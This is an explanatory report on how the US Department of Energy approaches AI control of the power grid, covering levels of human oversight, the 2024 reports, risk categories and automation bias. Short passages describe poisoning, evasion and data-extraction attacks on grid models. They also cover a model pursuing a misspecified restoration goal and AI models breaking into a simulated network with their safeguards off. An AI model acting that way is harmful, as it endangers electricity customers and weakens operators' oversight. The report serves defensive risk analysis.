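# The US Department of Energy on AI control of the power grid

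## How the grid is controlled and what the Department of Energy can decide

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) sets federal energy policy, funds energy research and oversees 17 national laboratories. Since 2024 it has published reports, funded programmes and built prototypes relevant to how much of the power grid artificial intelligence (AI) should run. DOE operates only a small part of the grid. Utilities and regional operators control the rest, under reliability rules that a separate regulator approves, so DOE influences the use of AI in most control rooms through advice and research funding. Some of the equipment run by utilities and regional operators acted automatically long before anyone proposed using AI in a control room.

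### Why supply must match demand

Large quantities of electricity are expensive to store, so generators have to produce power when customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, likens each of North America's four interconnections to a single large machine. All the conventional generators within an interconnection turn in step, and their common speed determines the frequency of the current, normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz). Frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Large swings can damage turbine blades. The loss of one big generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency as far away as Miami and Toronto.

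Power also flows along every path open to it, and operators cannot direct it with a valve as they would water. When a line fails, its load shifts at once to neighbouring lines and may overload them. Operators guard against this by testing contingencies in advance. Under the N-1 criterion, the grid must be able to lose its most important generator or line without pushing anything else past its emergency limits. After such a loss, operators generally have no more than 30 minutes to get the grid ready to survive another. In most areas they also prepare for two or more simultaneous losses, written as N-2, N-3 or, in general, N-k. The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in Ohio, crossed eastern Canada and cascaded into New York and New England.

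Operators in a control room follow all this through a supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA), which reads remote equipment and sends it commands. SCADA is part of a larger software package, the energy management system, which the North American Transmission Forum (NATF) described in a submission to DOE as the operator's primary tool. Operators use it to monitor the grid, predict its future state and change the status or output of equipment. The data they see are always slightly old. Most SCADA systems poll their data points in sequence every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards.

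### Control at different speeds

Some grid events end before an operator could read an alarm, while others last most of a day. Different kinds of control cover different parts of that range.

| Layer | Typical speed | What determines the action | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | A current, voltage or frequency reading crosses a preset limit | Engineers choose the limits beforehand |
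| Generator governors | From under a second to about a minute | Shaft speed departs from its target | Engineers choose the settings beforehand |
| Automatic generation control | New calculation every few seconds, response over minutes | A formula compares measured flows and frequency with the schedule | Operators monitor it and make manual adjustments |
| Dispatch | About every five minutes | An optimisation program looks for the cheapest outputs that respect the grid's limits | Operators oversee the results and can override them |
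| Restoration after a blackout | Hours, sometimes longer | Restoration plans and conditions on the ground | Operators direct the work |

A protective relay monitors a piece of equipment and, when a reading goes outside set limits, opens a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects the equipment. If a tree touches a line, the relay takes the line out of service. Other relays monitor the grid's frequency and, if it falls too low, cut off preselected blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system.

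In the more ordinary case, a power station fails and frequency starts to drop. The spinning mass of the remaining turbines slows the fall. Governors, which NERC compares to cruise control in a car, then admit more steam or water to the turbines. This stops the decline but does not return frequency to 60 Hz.

Automatic generation control finishes the job. Each balancing authority, the organisation that keeps supply and demand equal within one area, runs software that calculates an "area control error" in megawatts (MW):

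error = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter correction

B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz that sets how much the area must help its neighbours when frequency departs from schedule. NERC gives the example of an area with a bias of −50 that has arranged to buy 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first bracket gives −10. The frequency term is 10 × −50 × 0.01, or −5, and subtracting it adds 5. With no meter correction, the error is −5 MW, which means the area is generating 5 MW too little. Every term in the calculation is a measurement, a schedule or a setting that somebody chose. The software can then use the result to signal generators to raise their output.

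The fastest layers of control already change the grid without a person approving each action, and they do so by fixed rules. An engineer can work out from a relay's settings when it will trip, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data and has no comparable list of conditions to read. A readable rule can still have bad effects, since a relay that disconnects one line to protect it shifts that line's load on to others, but engineers can study the rule before they install it. The dispute over AI control is about which further decisions software should make, particularly the slower and more complicated ones that operators now make, and whether learned models are dependable enough to make them.

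Utilities have been slow to adopt AI. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*, Slate, Parisot and colleagues (2024) attribute the industry's conservatism to its high reliability standards and strict regulation. They also urge care in using generative AI, which produces text and other content, for critical decisions close to real time.

### Four levels of human involvement

Suppose a storm knocks out a transmission line, and the line beside it then carries 108 per cent of its rated load. Opening the right circuit breaker at a nearby substation would reroute some of the power and relieve the overload, but opening the wrong one would overload a third line.

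With *decision support*, AI analyses the problem or recommends a remedy, while a person decides and acts. The software might test a few hundred switching options and rank the best three. The operator then picks one and sends the command through SCADA, or rejects all three. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning in real-time operations this way, as a source of insights and recommendations for operators.

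In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, the software also prepares the command but doesn't act until a person approves it. If the operator is busy with another alarm, the breaker stays closed and the line stays overloaded.

A *human-on-the-loop* arrangement reverses that default. The AI opens the breaker while the operator watches, and the action stands unless the operator steps in, perhaps by closing the breaker again.

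Under *autonomous operation*, the AI opens the breaker without a person approving or supervising that action. Staff may have set the limits it works within, and they may read about the switching later in a log.

How much these distinctions matter depends on the time available. An operator may have several minutes to study a proposal when a line is overheating, but may not during a voltage collapse. If an event lasts two seconds, a person who is nominally "on the loop" can do very little to supervise the response. Terms also vary between documents. DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) calls decision support "AI-assisted" and uses "active control" for AI in the real-time control of energy equipment at any level of human involvement, so a system described as "active control" may or may not need a person's approval to act.

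### Who has authority over the grid

The organisations that run the equipment are the first to choose among these levels. FERC counts about 174 transmission operators and about 101 balancing authorities in the United States. Reliability coordinators oversee wide areas and have the highest operating authority. There are 13 in the Eastern interconnection, two in the Western and one in Texas. Some are regional organisations that run the grid for many utilities.

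These bodies must follow reliability standards, of which FERC has approved more than 100. Under a division of work that Congress set in 2005, NERC, a non-governmental corporation, develops and enforces the standards, and FERC must approve each one before it takes effect. FERC can order NERC to develop a standard but has no authority to write one itself. A binding national rule on AI in transmission control rooms would most naturally come through this process.

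Congress excluded local distribution facilities from the reliability law, so state regulators have most of the say there, including over many uses of AI to manage distributed energy resources, the small generators, batteries and controllable loads near customers. But FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and the Supreme Court has held that its authority extends to practices that directly affect wholesale rates. Slate and colleagues think regulators or courts could readily treat a utility's AI system as such a practice, even if the system operates locally. FERC's rules already affect when the line in the example above counts as overloaded, because a December 2021 order required transmission providers to adjust line ratings for air temperature.

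Congress created FERC in 1977 through the same act that organised DOE. FERC formally sits within the department, but its commissioners decide cases independently of the Energy Secretary. DOE itself funds research, advises industry and serves as the lead federal agency for risks to the energy sector. That last duty requires it to assess threats and coordinate responses, but gives it no general power to license control software or forbid a utility to use it.

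The Energy Secretary has one direct power over operations. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, quoted in a House Republican Policy Committee memo on the grid, allows the Secretary to require "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electricity" in an emergency. An April 2025 executive order told the department to speed up its procedures for issuing such orders (White House, 2025). A 202(c) order can keep a power station running through a shortage, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a person must approve a breaker command, because it deals with temporary emergencies and not with the everyday design of control rooms.

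The larger exception is the power marketing administrations, four agencies inside DOE that sell electricity from federal dams. Together they reach 34 states, according to DOE's *Power Marketing Administrations* page. Three of them, Bonneville, Southwestern and Western, operate transmission lines. The fourth, Southeastern, owns and operates none, so it has to buy transmission service from others, according to DOE's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). At a hearing of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee during the 2019–2020 Congress, Senator Martha McSally said the federal hydropower system had 34,000 miles of line. That is about 6 per cent of the more than 600,000 miles of transmission line that FERC counts.

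DOE is an operator as well as an adviser on those lines, and it could choose how involved humans are in its own control rooms. It would still have to comply with NERC's standards, because the 2005 law also covers federal power agencies.

### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

DOE published its main documents on AI and the grid in April 2024, in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave the department two tasks directly related to grid control (Federal Register, 2023). It required the lead agency for each critical infrastructure sector to assess, within 90 days and at least once a year after that, how AI might expose the sector to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. It also gave the Energy Secretary 180 days to publish a report on AI's potential to improve the planning, permitting, investment and operation of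 the grid. Other clauses asked DOE to develop tools for building foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), to open its computing facilities and AI testbeds to more partners, and to set up an office to coordinate AI work across the department.

One assignment concerned dangers and the other benefits. Neither asked DOE to decide which grid actions AI may take alone, and the resulting documents did not set out to do so. The order did include a way to turn advice into regulation. It told the Department of Homeland Security to write AI safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and then White House officials to coordinate steps towards making suitable parts of them mandatory. It only encouraged independent regulators, including FERC, to consider doing the same.

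The Department of Energy (DOE) presented its response on April 29, 2024. *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists CESER's initial risk assessment, two reports on AI for energy, and a review, by the department's Office of Electricity and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, of machine learning in power system operations.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as he later reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended the mandate behind the reports, including the duty to repeat the risk assessment every year, and the order's process for making guidelines mandatory. It did not in itself withdraw anything DOE had published. Executive Order 14179, issued the same month and published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials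 to review all actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

In May 2026 DOE's website still carried *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), which announced CESER's findings. This is weak evidence that the department still endorses them, since agencies leave many old pages online. The reports remain a public record of what the department and the experts it consulted thought in 2024. They were never legally binding on utilities, so an operator may use their technical advice or ignore it. DOE's current AI programme follows a different instruction, the November 2025 executive order that created the Genesis Mission.

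## What the 2024 reports say AI should and should not do

Three of the documents that DOE listed in April 2024 discuss how AI could help run the grid, and two of them share the title *AI for Energy*. All three are based on consultation with experts. They are good evidence of what experts thought at the time, but none includes measurements of how well AI performs on a working grid.

The department's own report, *AI for Energy: Opportunities for a Modern Grid and Clean Energy Economy* (by Keith Benes, Joshua Porterfield and Charles Yang), is mainly about the benefits AI could bring.

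*Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2024) is a research agenda for the following decade. About 100 specialists in AI and energy met at Argonne for two days in December 2023 and then worked on the text for three months, according to Argonne's *How artificial intelligence can transform U.S. energy infrastructure*. Eleven national laboratories contributed, and they had an interest in the outcome because they would be natural recipients of funding for the research. The chapter on the grid estimates that the work needs about 500 specialists and tens of thousands of graphics processors, and it ends by calling the careful use of AI "the only option" for managing such a complex system.

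CESER had the narrower job of assessing risks. It worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory under the executive order's 90-day deadline and sorted the possible uses of AI into ten categories and the risks into four.

Some people and institutions worked on more than one of these documents. Benes also sat on the programme committee for the laboratory report, and Lawrence Livermore contributed to both that report and CESER's. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent inquiries would be.

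### Human approval and the self-healing grid

The department's report lists five requirements for AI on the grid. One is a human in the loop, which, read strictly, means that a person must approve every action. The report's table of uses in grid operations fits that reading, because the uses it lists support operators rather than replace them.

Other passages describe more autonomous operation, including "self-healing" grids, AI that makes local decisions at the grid edge (where the network meets customers and their equipment), and automatic coordination of distributed energy resources.

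The conflict over self-healing is mostly about vocabulary. Engineers generally use the term for a network that locates a fault, isolates the damaged section and reroutes power to everyone else, often before an operator acts. Most of the department's examples of self-healing are only decision support, which gives operators better information about a problem or helps them respond to it.

Local decisions and automatic coordination are harder to reconcile with the human-in-the-loop requirement. Suppose a utility manages 100,000 home batteries and sends each one a new instruction every five minutes. That is about 333 instructions a second, too many for people to approve one at a time. A person could instead approve a schedule for the whole fleet, or set limits on how fast the batteries may charge. The requirement would then apply to that plan, and the software would send the individual commands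 on its own.

A bad instruction to one battery hardly matters, but the same instruction to 100,000 batteries, each able to deliver 5 kilowatts, shifts 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. The requirement therefore protects the grid only as well as the plan or limits that the person approves, and a person who approves a fleet-wide schedule without being able to check it adds little protection.

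### The case for speed

The department's report supports its case for AI with an example from the Western Interconnection, which has more than 50,000 assets whose failure could matter. Operators' software checks the loss of each one about every five minutes, or about 167 cases a second, a rate that conventional software can manage.

Pairs of failures are much more numerous. With *n* assets, the number of different pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2:

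50,000 × 49,999 / 2 = 1,249,975,000

Checking about 1.25 billion pairs of failures in five minutes would require about 4.2 million checks a second, 25,000 times the present rate. Adding every combination of three failures would raise the total to almost 21 trillion cases.

The laboratory report gives an example of what conventional computing can do. ExaSGD, a DOE project, used 4,096 nodes of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to study networks with 10,000 connection points. The calculation covered 1,000 contingencies and 32 forecasts of renewable output. No control room has a machine like Frontier to itself. However, ExaSGD solved an optimisation problem, which is harder than checking whether a given outage causes an overload, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

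A surrogate model, a fast AI approximation of a slower physics simulation, could narrow the gap. It would score all the pairs roughly and pass the worrying ones to a full simulation. Engineers could also discard many of the 1.25 billion pairs beforehand, since two small lines at opposite ends of the interconnection rarely affect each other. Accuracy would still be a problem, because a surrogate that misjudged one pair in a million would make about 1,250 errors in every five-minute cycle if it scored all the pairs.

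This is a strong argument for faster analysis, but it doesn't show that AI should act alone. The checking produces a warning that the grid could not survive a particular double failure. Neither failure has happened yet, so an operator often has time to read the warning and change a generator's output. An argument for autonomous operation must also show that the response has to come faster than a person can give it, or include more commands than a person can review.

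### What the laboratories said about real-time control

Argonne National Laboratory and its partners did make that further argument for some tasks. They expected that operators would eventually compute perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as many supervisory control signals as they do now, because so many small devices are joining the grid. Their proposals differ in how much they leave to a person.

| Task | Proposed use of AI | Person's part |
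|---|---|---|
| Emergency load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest) and islanding (separating a section that can run by itself) | "Semi-autonomous" assistance in real time | Operators work with the AI through a trusted workflow, but the point at which they approve an action is unclear |
| Response to attacks and equipment failures | Diagnose the cause, recommend actions and quickly neutralise the effect | Operators receive the recommendations, but their part in neutralising the effect is unclear |
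| Dispatch | Set generators' schedules and outputs at intervals of less than an hour | Unspecified |
| Coordination of distributed energy resources | Produce control signals for large numbers of small devices | Unspecified, though there would be too many signals to approve singly |

Under the dispatch proposal, AI could replace or speed up the optimisation software already used for dispatch, without changing the operators' role. Emergency control is a more difficult case. A learned system might be better than today's relays at selecting which customers to disconnect, but it might select badly in an emergency unlike any in its training data, and an operator would have no time to notice.

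In dispatch, every line and voltage has a limit, and a change at one generator alters the flows on many lines at once. A solution that breaks a limit even slightly may be unusable, which is a more serious problem than costing slightly more than the best solution. The laboratories judged that AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a score, typically lacks the accuracy to respect such limits. A designer can discourage violations by deducting points for each one, but this does not rule them out.

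Researchers reported progress with a method that corrects the AI's proposed decisions. The AI uses a compressed description of the possible decisions to propose one. A mathematical step called projection then moves the proposal into the set of decisions that satisfy the grid's limits. If the proposal would put 512 MW on a line rated for 500 MW, projection changes the generators' outputs until the flow is within the rating. The correction depends on an accurate model of the grid. If a line's rating in the model is out of date, the corrected decision can still overload that line.

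AI that controls equipment directly could also make the grid unstable. Its action changes the grid, and the changed grid supplies its next input, so an error too small to matter in a single forecast can grow each time the cycle repeats. The laboratories noted that many AI methods can't guarantee that the resulting swings will die away. They proposed research into models whose mathematical structure would provide that guarantee, such as models whose output can only rise as a certain input rises.

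Rare events cause trouble even for AI that only gives advice. If one record in 100,000 shows a blackout approaching, a model that never predicts a blackout will be right 99.999 per cent of the time but miss every blackout. The laboratories warned that training data with so few examples can bias a model towards the ordinary case. They wanted provable knowledge of a foundation model's limits before anyone used one in a system where mistakes are this serious.

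The laboratories set an even higher standard for autonomous operation of grids, reactors and power plants, writing that it has "no tolerance for failure". They illustrated the reliability they wanted with two imaginary systems. One is 99 per cent accurate for 80 per cent of the time and 50 per cent accurate for the rest, which averages 89.2 per cent. The other is 80 per cent accurate for 99 per cent of the time, so its average can't exceed 80.2 per cent. The laboratories preferred the second system, despite its lower average, because it spends far less time producing output no better than chance. The figures are only an illustration, since a controller that was wrong a fifth of the time would be no use on a real grid. But the preference matters for testing, because choosing between the two systems by average score would favour the one the laboratories thought more dangerous.

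The laboratories also accepted that an autonomous system would eventually meet conditions outside its design. They said it should then fall back on safe behaviour, call for a person and gather the data needed for a decision. This is sensible for slow problems, but in a fast one the person may arrive too late. Safe behaviour is also hard to define for a whole grid, where even a protective disconnection can spread an overload. In general, the laboratories did not consider good test scores enough. They also wanted methods with proofs of correctness and known conditions of failure, and a workforce able to diagnose faults.

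By contrast, their chapter on nuclear energy explicitly set a goal of unattended reactor operation, with remote centres coordinating several plants, though it also called this goal "semi-autonomous" operation.

### CESER's forecast and deployment since 2024

One of CESER's ten categories, active control, covers both software that waits for approval and software that acts alone. CESER thought autonomous AI was unlikely to be used in critical systems in the near term because errors there would be too harmful. It considered human-in-the-loop support a promising alternative.

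This was a forecast of what industry would do, and it did not prohibit utilities from installing autonomous controllers. CESER's reasoning could support more autonomy if testing showed that AI made fewer damaging errors than operators, or if events on the grid became too fast for operators to handle.

A prominent deployment since then has been cautious. In July 2025 OATI, a software company, announced a pilot of its generative AI product, Genie, with the California Independent System Operator, the balancing authority for about 80 per cent of California and part of Nevada. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) described this as the first time a US grid operator had deployed AI to help streamline its processes. That can be true only of generative AI, since grid operators had used machine learning in forecasting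 for years.

The pilot concerns the management of outages, mainly planned ones. A utility asks to take a line or generator out of service for maintenance, and the grid operator has to work out whether the remaining equipment can carry the load. California ISO said the pilot was meant to help it manage and coordinate these requests better. This is mostly office work done ahead of time, and staff can still catch a mistake in a summary before anyone opens a breaker.

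OATI's staff trained Genie's underlying models on the operator's past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures, and wrote artificial test cases, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Genie has four agents, programs that each carry out part of the task, and in July 2025 the operator's staff were testing them one at a time. The developers feared that a complete system would be harder to check, because AI can hallucinate (produce plausible but false statements). The laboratories had asked in 2024 for language-model "decision coaches" that don't hallucinate, but the California team evidently did not assume that its system was free of hallucinations.

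The aim was to integrate the pilot by December 2025, but California ISO's review of that year still called it a pilot, and its status in 2026 is unclear. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state*, a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, raised the possibility of the software eventually triggering real-time decisions to reroute power. That would move the software from decision support to active control, which would require much stronger evidence than success at sorting maintenance requests.

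The pilot is consistent with CESER's forecast but is only a weak test of it, because one cautious project is little evidence of what other operators are doing. Other reported uses also fall short of direct control of equipment. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, on AI-driven forecasting. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that DOE is now funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, but funding a tool is not the same as letting it control equipment.

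Utility Dive's collection also covers a New York audit of utilities' use of AI that cited a "growing dependency" as a risk. Utilities can depend on AI without giving it control. If operators rely on an AI forecast every day and stop questioning it, an error in the forecast can affect the grid even though a person approves every command.

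## The risks the department names and the safeguards it relies on

CESER's 2024 assessment divides the risks of AI in the energy system into unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile use of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. A safeguard that works well against one of these risks may give no protection against another.

### Failures without an attacker

Unintentional failures include bias, extrapolation and misalignment. A biased model performs worse for some places or people, often because its training data covers them poorly. If a utility trains an outage detector on smart meter readings, the detector may be slow to find faults in districts where few homes have smart meters.

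Extrapolation means using a model in conditions unlike those it learned from. A demand model fitted to summers that never passed 38°C has no examples of demand at 43°C. It will still produce a forecast, often with no sign that the forecast is close to a guess.

A misaligned model pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they intended. Suppose engineers tell a program to reconnect as many customers per hour as possible after a storm. It will reconnect a block of flats with 400 electricity meters before a hospital with one, and an engineer who checks only the program's score will find nothing wrong.

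CESER also counts a side effect of AI, its electricity use, among these risks. One utility's forecasting software adds little demand, but the large data centres that train and run AI models can strain the grid that AI is meant to help manage.

### Attacks on AI, with AI and through its suppliers

CESER's second category covers attacks on AI that a utility already uses. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. A poisoned demand forecast might be accurate on most days and far too low on a few. In an evasion attack, the model is sound but the attacker disguises its input, so that an intrusion detection program, for example, classifies hostile traffic as normal. In data extraction, the attacker recovers confidential information from a model, such as customers' habits or the location of important equipment. This changes nothing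 on the grid, so an operator monitoring the grid would have no reason to notice.

Unlike the other risks, hostile use of AI can affect a utility that has no AI of its own. An attacker can use a model to find weaknesses in ordinary software or to write convincing messages that trick employees. A utility that refused to install AI would also give up whatever help AI offers in defence.

Such attacks have now been demonstrated, at least in simulation. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. The simulation, Zero Energy, imitates a company's computer network, not a power grid. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*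 (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The last category, supply chain compromise, concerns the models, code and data that utilities get from others. If an attacker alters a component before a utility installs it, the attack may bypass the utility's own defences. Other utilities may also use the same component. Planning for the loss of one or two pieces of equipment works because most failures are local, but a fault in a model shared by 30 control rooms could affect all of them at once.

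### A storm outside the training data

The consequences of extrapolation depend heavily on who acts, as an invented example shows. A utility owns ten battery sites, each of which can deliver 20 MW and store 40 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for two hours at full power. The AI model that plans their use was trained on data from five mild winters. In those winters, a site that stopped reporting almost always had a broken modem and a healthy battery, so the model treats any site that stops reporting as available.

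Then an ice storm disables six of the ten battery sites, leaving four that can supply at most 80 MW. At 3 pm the model predicts that demand will exceed the output of the running power stations by 150 MW between 6 pm and 8.30 pm. It schedules all ten sites to run at 15 MW each to fill the gap. The utility has an idle 100 MW gas turbine that needs two hours' notice, but the model leaves it off because the batteries appear to be enough.

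If the model only advises, the operator has until 4 pm to find the mistake and order the turbine to start. A phone call to one of the silent sites might raise doubts. With the turbine running, the four good sites would have to supply only 50 MW between them, and their 160 MWh would last more than three hours. But an operator who is busy with fallen lines may accept the plan without checking it, and the utility will then be short of power at 6 pm even though a person made the decision.

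Now suppose the model acts while the operator supervises. It sends its commands at 6 pm, and 90 MW fails to arrive. The operator can see the shortfall within seconds, and neighbouring areas cover it for a while. Raising the four good sites to full power recovers 20 MW. The turbine can't supply power until 8 pm, so the operator has to cover the other 70 MW by drawing on reserves or cutting off customers. Supervision limits the damage, but it comes too late to reverse the decision that caused it, to leave the turbine off at 3 pm.

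If the model acts alone, the result depends on what it does when some batteries fail to respond. A crude controller would keep trying to meet its 150 MW target by running the working sites at full power. The grid would be 70 MW short until 8 pm, when those sites' batteries ran out, and 150 MW short for the last half-hour. A better controller would call for the turbine as soon as the shortfall appeared, perhaps sooner than a busy operator would.

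A fixed rule against counting any battery that has not reported in the past five minutes would have prevented the problem in all three arrangements. The model would then have counted 80 MW of batteries and ordered the turbine at 3 pm. However, the rule would also make the utility burn gas on some ordinary evenings because a broken modem had kept a battery from reporting.

### How well people catch the errors

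CESER concluded that people can mitigate most of the risks it identified. Where AI changes physical processes, CESER thought human supervision could often contain the worst risks. The storm example partly supports this, because a supervisor who knows that ice has brought down lines all over the county has information the model lacks, and at 3 pm still has time to use it.

But CESER also warned that operators could come to rely too heavily on AI decision support, which would weaken its main safeguard.

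Psychologists have studied the problem mostly in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation while doing a tracking task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they sometimes followed its instructions when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Students without the aid monitored the instruments better. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found the same kinds of error among professional pilots. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes.

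Neither experiment involved grid operators, who train for different emergencies and usually work in teams. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a person in the room will notice a bad recommendation, particularly when other work competes for their attention. Storms create a lot of other work, and they are also when a model is most likely to face conditions outside its training data.

The 2003 blackout shows that operators make mistakes without AI too, since no learned model was involved, but it also supports CESER's warning. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its *Final Report* (2004) that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed on the afternoon of the blackout and that the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. They took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was in good order.

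If a model makes a bad plan with probability *p* and the operator catches a fraction *c* of the bad plans, the share that gets through is *p*(1 − *c*). If the model makes 10 bad plans in every 1,000, an alert operator who catches 90 per cent of them lets through 1, while a complacent operator who catches 40 per cent lets through 6. If the same operator would make 20 bad plans in 1,000 without AI, then even poorly supervised AI is an improvement on average.

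The average can mislead, though. Suppose half of the model's plans are wrong during severe storms. The complacent operator would then let through 300 bad plans out of every 1,000 plans reviewed, when mistakes do the most harm. All these figures are invented, and CESER's public summary doesn't include real ones. Anyone defending or rejecting human supervision as a safeguard needs estimates of *p* and *c* for bad days as well as ordinary ones.

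Forgoing AI also has drawbacks. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND pointed to benefits such as lower peak demand, more efficient wind farms and easier integration of large numbers of electric vehicles. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory wrote that ageing equipment and distributed energy resources now require faster decisions than traditional approaches were designed to deliver. But a utility that refuses AI loses these benefits only if the AI would have worked, and the same workbook cites data from across industries in which 95 per cent of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments.

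*AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, advises policymakers to prioritize applications that are immediately useful and easy to expand, while moderating the risks. A utility following that advice would probably begin with forecasting and maintenance, where a person has hours to find a mistake, and leave emergency control for later.

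### What the assessment leaves out

The summary that the Department of Energy released in April 2024 gives no probabilities for the risks and doesn't measure the harm they could do. An audit of the full assessments suggests that they lacked these figures too, so the department probably didn't omit them from the summary to keep a ranked list of the grid's weaknesses from attackers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined all 17 AI risk assessments that federal agencies had submitted under Executive Order 14110. The assessments covered 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, and one subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared them with six steps that GAO considered the foundation of a sound assessment.

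| Step | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | All 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

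GAO did not reveal which results belonged to which sector, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. Only findings that hold for all 17 assessments can be applied to CESER's. CESER's assessment fully identified uses of AI, but it did not combine the likelihood and impact of its risks to measure how serious they were, and it did not fully match safeguards to risks. Only one of the 17 assessments estimated likelihood at all, and no public information indicates whether it was CESER's.

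These omissions make it hard to decide where to spend money. The simplest measure of risk multiplies likelihood by harm. Suppose the battery failure in the storm would happen once in ten years and cost $5 million, while a supply chain compromise would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $2 billion. The expected losses are $500,000 and $2 million a year, so the rarer event deserves more attention. But if the compromise would happen only once in 10,000 years, its expected loss falls to $200,000 a year and the battery failure comes first. A list of risks without numbers isn't enough to decide which should come first, even with a general assurance that most of them can be mitigated.

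The agencies explained the gaps to GAO by saying that 90 days was very little time, that AI was changing quickly, and that there was little data on how their sectors used it. The Department of Homeland Security, which collected the assessments, had also not asked for likelihoods in the template it gave them. The template's suggested categories were attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures in design and implementation. CESER improved on these by adding a separate category for the software supply chain.

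The department's reliance on human supervision was not unusual, however. Homeland Security's review of the assessments found that agencies proposed human monitoring of automated processes, along with checks on data and models. One assessment, from a sector that GAO did not name, also proposed backup systems and a "kill switch" for AI that an attacker had compromised. On a grid, the value of such a switch depends on what takes over afterwards, since turning off the battery model at 6 pm, for example, would not have started the turbine.

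*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar judgement to CESER's. It predicts that AI will improve the detection of cyber threats but also create new ones that infrastructure operators must deal with. The paper agrees with CESER on the kinds of risk but doesn't supply the missing measurements.

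### CESER's work on AI risk since 2024

CESER promised an updated assessment for late 2024 but does not appear to have published one. It may have prepared a confidential version, since the agencies were due to finish a second round of assessments by the end of January 2025. On January 20, President Trump revoked the order that required those assessments.

Homeland Security told GAO that agencies cannot develop new sector assessments until the government finishes a review, under a March 2025 executive order, of a 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure. GAO's recommendation for better guidance was still open in July 2026. Homeland Security expected to carry it out by March 31, 2027, more than three years after CESER submitted its first assessment.

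CESER has turned from assessing AI risks to building defences against some of them. Its main programme is AI-FORTS. The Department of Energy's page *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the programme's three aims: to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, to use AI for defence, and to protect the AI that helps to "operate, control, or defend" energy systems. The department's *Strategic Plan* (2026), which sets CESER's goals up to 2030, repeats these aims and adds an expanded testbed for AI.

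The reference to AI that operates or controls energy systems doesn't mean that CESER has abandoned its 2024 doubt that autonomous AI would enter critical systems soon. AI can help to control equipment with a person approving each step, and most of the AI-FORTS work that CESER has described supports people. CESER and Sandia National Laboratories are developing a tool that helps utility operators detect cyber threats and locate their source, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes the programme as giving human decision-makers useful information together with measures of confidence. These measures could reduce overreliance on AI if they are accurate, but a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction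 about a storm unlike any in its training data.

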